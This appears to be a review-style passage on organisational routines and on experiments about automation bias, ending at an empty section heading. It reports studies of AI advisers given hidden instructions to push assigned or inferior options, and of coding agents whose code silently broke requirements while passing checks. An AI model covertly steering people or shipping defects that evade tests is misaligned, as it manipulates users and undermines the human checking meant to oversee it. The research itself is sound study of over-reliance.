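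The best-known example of path dependence is a technology, the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it stayed dominant despite more efficient alternatives. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, arguing that there was only weak evidence that the Dvorak layout, QWERTY's main rival, was better. If they are right, the keyboard is an example of a lasting standard but not evidence that the market chose an inferior one.

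Sydow and colleagues distinguish path dependence from several similar ideas. Hannan and Freeman expect inertia in all organisations as they grow and age, whereas path dependence affects only some and requires a process that reinforces itself. In escalating commitment, decision-makers try to justify themselves by putting more money into a course that has been failing from the start, but a path-dependent routine usually succeeds for a long time first.

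Complementarity may explain why removing one outdated routine can be difficult. Kremser and Schreyögg (2016), in *Dynamics of Interrelated Routines*, argue that specialised routines develop into a finely tuned cluster, and that people have to fit any new routine into this cluster. A hospital's paper form, for example, may be easy to replace on the ward but very hard to replace in the billing office.

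### How a harmful practice can spread

Vermeulen argues that competition does not necessarily eliminate a routine that seriously weakens firms, even though the routine might be expected to disappear along with them. He considers the extreme case of a practice that shortens the life of every firm that adopts it, and assumes that firms are free to drop it. He concludes that the practice can still persist under three conditions.

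People must associate the practice with success. Vermeulen describes several ways in which this can happen:

- Imitators may copy only the visible part of a complex method. Total quality management often allowed Japanese firms in the 1970s to stop inspecting finished products, but imitators who dropped the inspections without the earlier quality controls may well have harmed themselves.
- The practice may have worked in another industry or an earlier period. This applies most directly to outdated routines, since newcomers can adopt one on the strength of its past record.
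- A firm that was already successful may have introduced it. Many companies copied General Electric's management programmes for this reason.
- It may bring quick gains before the harm appears, as when fertility clinics raised their success rates by turning away difficult patients.

The harm must also be hard to trace, a condition that Vermeulen calls causal ambiguity. Many things affect a firm's performance, so managers who see poor results may not know which practice to blame. Delay makes the harm even harder to trace. Repeated cost-cutting, for example, raises profits at once, while the loss of morale and experienced staff comes later and is harder to observe. Managers who look to competitors may see recent adopters doing well and conclude that the practice helps.

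Finally, the practice must spread faster than it causes its adopters to fail. Vermeulen compares it to a virus, which dies out if it kills its host before infecting another. In the simplest case, each early adopter must pass the practice on to more than one other firm, on average, before failing or dropping it. A harmful practice must therefore be easy to copy. It also spreads best in industries where firms have many contacts, such as shared directors, consultants and staff who change jobs.

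Vermeulen illustrated the theory with a simulation of 1,000 firms placed at random in a space where firms mainly imitate their nearest neighbours. One firm starts with the practice. In each three-month period, a firm is more likely to adopt the practice if more of its neighbours have it, and more likely to drop it if neighbouring adopters go bankrupt while firms without it survive.

In Vermeulen's model, a firm without the practice has a 2% chance of failing in each quarter. Adopting the practice lowers this to 1% for the first ten quarters, then raises it to 32%. Life expectancy without the practice is 49 quarters, or 12.3 years. Vermeulen reports a life expectancy of 5 years with it, but his formula gives about 11.4 quarters, or just under three years.

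Nearly every firm in the simulation had adopted the practice within 7 years. Bankruptcies then shrank the industry, which reached a steady state after about 10 years with most firms still using the practice. Some firms dropped it, but not in growing numbers. Firms without the practice also failed from time to time, which made the harm it caused harder to recognise.

The result depends partly on how new firms enter. Each quarter, 15 firms enter, plus one more for every four that fail, so in a steady state about 20 enter and 20 leave. At least 15 enter however badly the existing firms are doing, so there are always new firms that could adopt the practice. Fewer founders might enter a real industry with such a high failure rate.

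In another version, a firm's survival depended largely on its quality relative to competitors rather than its absolute quality. Vermeulen gives the example that people who need a bank account will choose a bank even if all banks are bad, but may stop eating out if all restaurants are bad. In this version, the practice again persisted and substantially more firms remained, because a handicap does less damage to each firm once most of its competitors share it.

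Vermeulen's simulation shows that a harmful practice can persist under these assumptions, but not how often this happens. Hannan and Freeman expect organisations that avoid changing their core features to outlive those that attempt it. In Vermeulen's theory, by contrast, firms with the harmful practice die sooner, and the practice survives because others have copied it.

### The case for inertia

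Feldman and Pentland argue that routines can be a source of change. They base this argument on a distinction between a routine's ostensive aspect, the general idea of how it goes, and its performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. People can notice what worked on one occasion and change the general idea accordingly, as Feldman's fieldwork illustrates.

This is a good objection to the view that routines never change by themselves, but a weaker one to the theories of lock-in and competency traps, which allow for some change. Sydow and colleagues use Feldman and Pentland's distinction to explain how daily practice can vary while the underlying pattern stays fixed. In a competency trap, small improvements make the old routine harder to leave. Sailer, Loscher and Kaiser found in *Coordinated Interdependence* (2023), a study of project work, that changes in single routines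 can also make the wider organisation less flexible.

Others argue that inertia can be useful. Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Inertia in Routines*, model an organisation as a set of interdependent routines that adapts to its environment. When some routines are slow to change, the organisation may change its routines in a different order, which can lead to a better combination.

Suppose a firm's current routines yield 5. Changing only the way it takes orders would yield 6, changing only its deliveries would yield 7, and changing both would yield 4. A firm that changes its order-taking first reaches 6 and stops, because changing deliveries as well would make things worse. If order-taking is slow to change, the firm may change its deliveries first and reach 7. If deliveries are slow to change, it may instead stop at 6, so inertia in this example adds variation without guaranteeing improvement.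 Yi and colleagues accordingly call the variation "potentially useful".

Keeping a routine can also be sensible when nobody knows what it is for. Suppose a weekly safety check costs a factory £2,000 a year, and its managers think there is a 5% chance that the check still prevents losses averaging £100,000 a year. The expected benefit is £5,000 a year, so they should keep the check even though it is probably useless. A conclusive investigation would have a 95% chance of showing that they can drop it, an expected saving of £1,900 a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the investigation is worth up to £19,000.

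Stopping a check and waiting may not show whether it is needed. If the check prevents an accident that would otherwise happen about once in 20 years, there is about a 60% chance of no such accident in ten years without it. Managers could then conclude that the check was useless when they had only been lucky, which is how normalisation of deviance can begin.

Uncertainty about what a routine does can protect it even when it is harmful. Vermeulen notes that causal ambiguity makes it hard to predict what will happen if a firm abandons a practice, so people may stick with it despite their doubts. Such caution is easier to defend when the possible loss is large and a test would be expensive than when an organisation could safely try stopping the routine in one department but never does.

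### Which claims could be shown false

Most of these theories make at least one claim that evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Stored skill | A group finds a routine no harder to replace after years of use than after a few days |
| Truce | People who would lose influence from a change resist it no more than anyone else |
| Selection for reliability | Organisations that change their core features fail no more often than similar ones that do not |
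| Competency trap | An organisation keeps the old practice even after gaining enough experience to do better with the new one |
| Legitimacy | A procedure continues unchanged long after outsiders stop expecting it |
| Path dependence | No self-reinforcing mechanism was at work |
| Spread of harmful practices | Practices whose harm is quick and obvious last as long as those whose harm is delayed |

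A single finding of this kind would usually rule out an explanation for one case rather than refute the theory. If a procedure survives after outsiders lose interest, for example, the organisation may have adopted it to gain legitimacy and may now keep it because of a truce. The explanations become circular when the only evidence for a truce or a trap is that the routine has survived. Researchers therefore need separate evidence, such as records of who opposed a change or how well staff could perform the alternative.

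Sydow and colleagues require a researcher who claims path dependence to identify the rigidity, find the self-reinforcing mechanism behind it and search for the event that set it off. The claim fails without such a mechanism. They are less strict about inefficiency. They ask for a superior alternative that the organisation cannot adopt, but also accept cases where the harm lies in the future and the researcher can offer only "good reasoning". That exception makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any stable routine might become inefficient one day.

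Field data cannot refute the formal results in the same way, because Hannan and colleagues' theorem follows from its assumptions, and one working example in Vermeulen's simulation is enough to show that a harmful practice can persist. Researchers can, however, test whether real organisations meet the assumptions. Vermeulen also offers propositions that data could contradict, including that harmful practices are more likely to persist if they are simple to copy and if firms in the industry have many ties to one another. Testing these propositions requires following both the practice and the firms over time, including the firms that failed.

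Feldman and Pentland claim that routines can produce change. A few clear cases are enough to support this claim, and it is compatible with other routines staying the same. A claim about how often routines change in response to new conditions would be easier to contradict. To test it, researchers would need a sample of routines chosen before they knew which ones had adapted.

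## Experiments with alarms, classifiers and other decision aids

Experimenters can decide in advance when an automated aid will be wrong, make the evidence against it easy to see, and count how many people follow it anyway. Psychologists did this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s and found that participants often deferred to the aid. Later experiments with X-rays, school exercises, company reports and pictures of aircraft gave more mixed results, and in some of them people ignored good advice.

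### The cockpit experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers to do three cockpit tasks at once on a computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system handled a constant share of the faults for some volunteers, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the changing system caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those with a constant one. The changing system was no less reliable on average than the two constant ones taken together, so constant reliability apparently made people stop looking.

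Mosier and colleagues (1998) had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not carrying out an instruction the pilots had entered. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although their displays showed what had happened. At another point, a message warned of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, yet pilots told the researchers that such a message would not be enough on its own to establish a fire. When explaining the decision afterwards, 67% remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

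Those false memories are a reason to distrust people's explanations of why they followed a machine. The shutdowns are harder to interpret, because a pilot who thinks a fire even slightly likely may have good grounds to act, and there was no comparison group without the automated warning.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people working with and without a decision aid. Eighty students did a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. It was usually right, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation on six other occasions. Students without the computer responded correctly to the unannounced events 97% of the time, compared with 59% for students with it. Students with the computer also followed its wrong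 recommendations 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and were always accurate.

The gap of 38 percentage points in omission errors is good evidence of automation bias, but there is no unaided figure to compare with the 65%.

In a systematic review also titled *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled results from studies of clinical decision aids. When the aid was wrong, people who used it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without it (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). This increase is relative, so doctors who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 unaided would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. The students' omission errors rose far more steeply, from 3% to 41%, partly because they almost never missed an event without the aid. Doctors often get hard cases wrong on their own, which leaves fewer correct decisions that wrong advice could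 change.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the eight suggestions were correct. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

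Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Of the two times the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times, while another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians resisted the advice both times. Labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, even though the radiologists had a lower opinion of AI advice.

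On this evidence, the doctors erred by relying on advice, whatever its source. AI advice can still do harm. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may show its answer before they have looked. Some of the wrong diagnoses would have occurred without advice, but the experiment had no unaided group to show how many. Two of the X-rays on which wrong advice did the most damage involved known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart.

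*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
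|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct but helped considerably when they were wrong, though mostly in the top group, which had only five members. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored without help, so these gaps include that benefit as well as the harm done by wrong advice.

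The pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues used as their example of strong automation bias comes closer to isolating the harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 cases, 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. This is in line with the rates of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found in other branches of medicine.

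The 7% is a share of all the assisted judgements, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among the judgements where this error was possible. But the experts never repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate the same image twice often give two different answers, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency that happened to agree with the AI.

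The experts' estimates were nevertheless more accurate on average with the AI. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Experts did not switch from right to wrong more often under the countdown, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Statistically, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the final answers and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55, so most of the AI's influence consisted of small shifts that crossed no threshold.

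### Teachers who checked a machine's marking

The harm from wrong advice can also depend on the direction of the mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which they attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and asked what mark the exercise deserved. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

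Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark of 5. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the supposed source made no significant difference. The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and close to zero among the rest, although some of these differences between groups could be due to chance.

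Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it more competent, and attribute 73% of the effect to this. That explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient version. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The evidence for the deference itself is stronger, because teachers saw randomly assigned labels, but the effect is a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale.

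### When a correction takes work

In these experiments, disagreeing with the aid took no more effort than agreeing. At work, however, people who reject a suggestion often have to supply a better one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report* cites, describes an experiment that added this extra work for some of its 2,784 participants, all recruited online. Participants checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's. Half the participants only had to say whether each figure was right. The other half also had to type in the correct value if they said it was wrong.

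Having to type a value led people to let more wrong figures through, but it also made them less likely to change correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% among those who had to type a value and 66% among those who did not, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the participants were and how long they took. The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept the figures they saw, as the effort theory predicts.

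Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how often the system is wrong and which mistakes matter. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score contained errors. If software erred only once in a hundred cases, a rule that discourages corrections would probably improve overall accuracy by preventing unnecessary changes. But it would also let through more of the software's errors, which the person checking is there to catch.

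A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants who were sceptical about AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but this comparison covers only the 1,230 who had taken a survey of attitudes a week earlier. The experiment did not assign attitudes, so sceptics may have differed from other participants in other ways.

### People who turn down good advice

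Other experiments point in the opposite direction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, participants saw forecasts and the true results for the model, a person, both or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The model was more accurate but still made visible errors, and people seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily.

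Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from algorithms. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The researchers measured the weight people gave to the advice as (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the initial guess, A the advice and F the final guess. Someone who first says 70 kilograms, hears 80 and then says 73 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. People gave identical advice an average weight of 0.30 when they thought it came from other people and 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm. In another experiment, national security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

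Experts can undervalue a good machine in medicine as well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If both readings are based on the same shadow, their agreement should not add much confidence.

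Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on advice and how often they rejected correct advice in the same task. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. By the researchers' count, the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%.

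The second pair of figures is probably much too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with such advice. The comparison includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This must have happened often, because cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. Even without that problem, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a person who does not switch may be confident in their own answer rather than averse to the algorithm.

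The difference between the two groups in accepting wrong advice is more believable. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but they did not assign anyone to receive that training. The public had also scored only 52% in practice on questions with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, which suggests that many had not learned the task or were not trying. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public did not respond to this information.

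A third pattern is that people follow advice when it suits them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. People did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert in any of them. The second experiment, with members of the public, produced the result about teachers with Moroccan-sounding names, which held whether the score came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment repeated the test with civil servants and did not find the pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If so, the result may not apply to officials elsewhere or in other years.

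### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what people had to decide. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments on how people interact with machines, conclude that people willingly rely on automated support, sometimes too much, but dislike handing a decision over completely. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to stake their pay on the model's forecasts or do without them, whereas those in *Algorithm Appreciation* could take as much or as little of the advice as they liked. The same person could therefore reject the forecasts in the first study and use the advice in the second without contradiction.

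It also matters whether people make their own judgement before they see the advice. The cadets, the people guessing weights and the pathologists did so, but the radiologists who read X-rays and mammograms, the teachers and the people checking emissions figures had the advice from the start. Someone who starts with the machine's answer has to do extra work to find out that it is wrong, and in the cockpit simulations that work also meant looking away from another task. People who have already worked out their own answer have done most of the checking, and need a reason to abandon that answer.

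Task difficulty affects whether people can recognise an error. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. By Jovchevski and colleagues' standard, many of the misses in the last group may not be automation bias, because untrained people could hardly have known better. But people can also be misled by an aid when the task is easy. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people did the easy task of sorting pictures by their proportions of dark and light cells. Those who worked with a biased AI made more errors than unaided people on the one type of picture that the AI got wrong, and almost no errors on the others.

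Experience of a system's errors has had different effects in different studies. In *Algorithm Aversion*, it made people reluctant to use the model, while Parasuraman's volunteers stayed alert when their system had periods of poor performance. Lyell and Coiera's review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, likewise found across several studies that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But in the emissions experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This is probably because people react to errors they know about. The forecasters learned the true results, whereas the people checking emissions had to notice the early errors for themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to become suspicious.

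### What planted errors cannot show

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the aid's errors and made them frequent. The aid was wrong in about 12% of the events in the students' flight task and on 30% of the later mammograms. The resulting figures describe what people do when an aid is wrong, but not how much harm it does overall, which also depends on how often it is wrong.

For example, the least experienced mammogram readers scored 79.7% when the AI's suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, their accuracy with it is 79.7 − 59.9w percent. Assuming they would score 70% without suggestions, the AI helps them only if w is below about 0.16. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, it would make them less accurate. At 5%, it would raise their accuracy to about 77%, even though they would be just as likely to follow its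 wrong suggestions.

That calculation assumes that people behave the same way at any error rate, and the experiment with constant and changing reliability gives reason to doubt it. Readers who have seen a thousand correct suggestions may check less than readers who have seen ten. If so, experiments with frequent errors underestimate how likely people are to follow a wrong suggestion. People who know they are in a study may also look out for tricks, which would lead to the same underestimate. Low stakes could instead lead to an overestimate, because the teachers were marking an invented exercise and the radiologists had no patient, so they may have taken less care than they would at work.

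Planted errors are also more clear-cut than real ones. A researcher needs cases in which the aid is definitely wrong and the proof is available, whereas the evidence against a real system is often ambiguous. The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a working AI whose mistakes nobody had designed. But the AI was accurate on only about half the images, partly because many came from sources unlike those the researchers had trained it on, so its errors were natural but unusually common. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand cases, a researcher would need some 50,000 readings to observe 50 errors, and it would be hard to recruit radiologists for a study of that size.

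## Experiments with language models and AI agents

The aids in the cockpit and X-ray experiments gave an alarm, a score or a category. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gives advice in fluent sentences, with reasons, and can answer open-ended questions. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by editing files and running programs. Someone who works with an agent may receive finished work to approve without having followed how the agent produced it.

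Both changes could make automation bias worse. A well-argued recommendation may persuade people whom a bare score would not, and the evidence that a finished piece of work is wrong may be buried deep inside it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to defer, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same advice in fluent and in terse form. Researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of how often people go along with a model or agent when they have reason not to.

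### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice.

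That gap of 11.6 percentage points is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 23 points lower. Some of this difference arose because ChatGPT helped the doctors who received sound advice, but the trial can't show how much because every group used ChatGPT. All the doctors had also been trained, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. Researchers have since tried other remedies with physicians, including nudges.

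Doctors can also make too little use of a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises later work suggesting that doctors may benefit more if they also receive AI-literacy training. If training works by making doctors more willing to use a model, it will help them when the model is right but may hurt them when it is wrong.

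The doctors in both trials worked from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with patients present, which found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes.

### Analysts and an agent with a preference

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They recruited 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating whether an advisory service had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive,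 and then recommended either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

The work involved four choices on which competent analysts could differ, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. For example, the analysts could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

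On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but some of that agreement was coincidence. The analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Assuming that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option anyway, and the agent favoured that option half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

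Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to abandon. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

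Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although they recalled most of their decisions accurately. The 15% figure does not necessarily mean that the other analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, because people asked to justify a choice naturally give their reasons and may see no need to say who thought of them first. However, a manager reading those justifications could not tell how much the agent had contributed.

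The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent still influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The trial used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years or less of professional experience. KIberblick also reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An ordinary agent is not told to take sides, though it may still do so. When it was not told to take sides, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

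The agent also seems to have made the work much better. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips determined the agent's preferences, not who had an agent, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the improvement. Even so, an analyst who refused the agent's help to stay independent would probably have done worse work.

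### When both options are defensible

Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance normally assumes a right answer, but their analysts' task had none. An analyst with no strong view who hears a sound argument for measuring yield per hectare and adopts that measure has made a defensible choice and overlooked no contrary evidence. Described this way, the deference is hard to call an error or automation bias.

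Analyses that rely on the same agent are less independent, which matters when other people treat them as separate opinions. Suppose ten teams each choose between two equally attractive options. If they decide for themselves, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2%. If they all use an agent with the same preference and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance is about 22%. A reader would take the ten teams' agreement as strong evidence for the option, even though most of it came from the shared agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus.

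The trial measured how often analysts made recommendations that contradicted their own estimates, which would be a mistake by any standard. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would extend the service, so an analyst who estimated a gain of 1% should not have recommended extending it. The agent's preference raised the rate of such contradictions by an estimated 23 percentage points, but with only 50 analysts this too could be chance (p = 0.11).

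People can also follow an AI adviser towards a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, who asked 233 people to rate four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. At least three-quarters of the participants still called those advisers helpful. However, the participants were not experts in the subject and had less reason than the analysts to trust their own judgement.

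### Programmers checking an agent's code

People who use coding agents tend to decide what to do and leave most decisions about how to do it to the agent, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). They then have to judge code they did not write. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a visible defect in two others, where the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the defect was silent, meaning that the code broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

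Participants readily noticed the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had skipped checking altogether.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
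| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which handed over the judgement they were there to provide. The theory that people defer to save effort explains only part of this, since many participants made an effort but used a check that could not have exposed the defect.

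A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits Lee and See's account of trust, in which a success restores trust and so reduces checking. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people, and participants caught a similar share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%), so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

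Programming skill appeared to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used an agent on a company's data science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often left parts unfinished so they could examine the agent's output.

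*Looks Fine to Me* had no comparison group that wrote the same functions without an agent. Programmers also leave defects in their own code, so the 61% of silent defects that survived cannot all be attributed to automation bias. Some defects were very hard to find. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task, where the contrary evidence may not have been accessible to a beginner in practice.

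The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks, and participants saw their results halfway through. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before seeing the results and 51% afterwards. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. People who use an agent that is nearly always right have less reason to be suspicious.

### A classifier that gets worse

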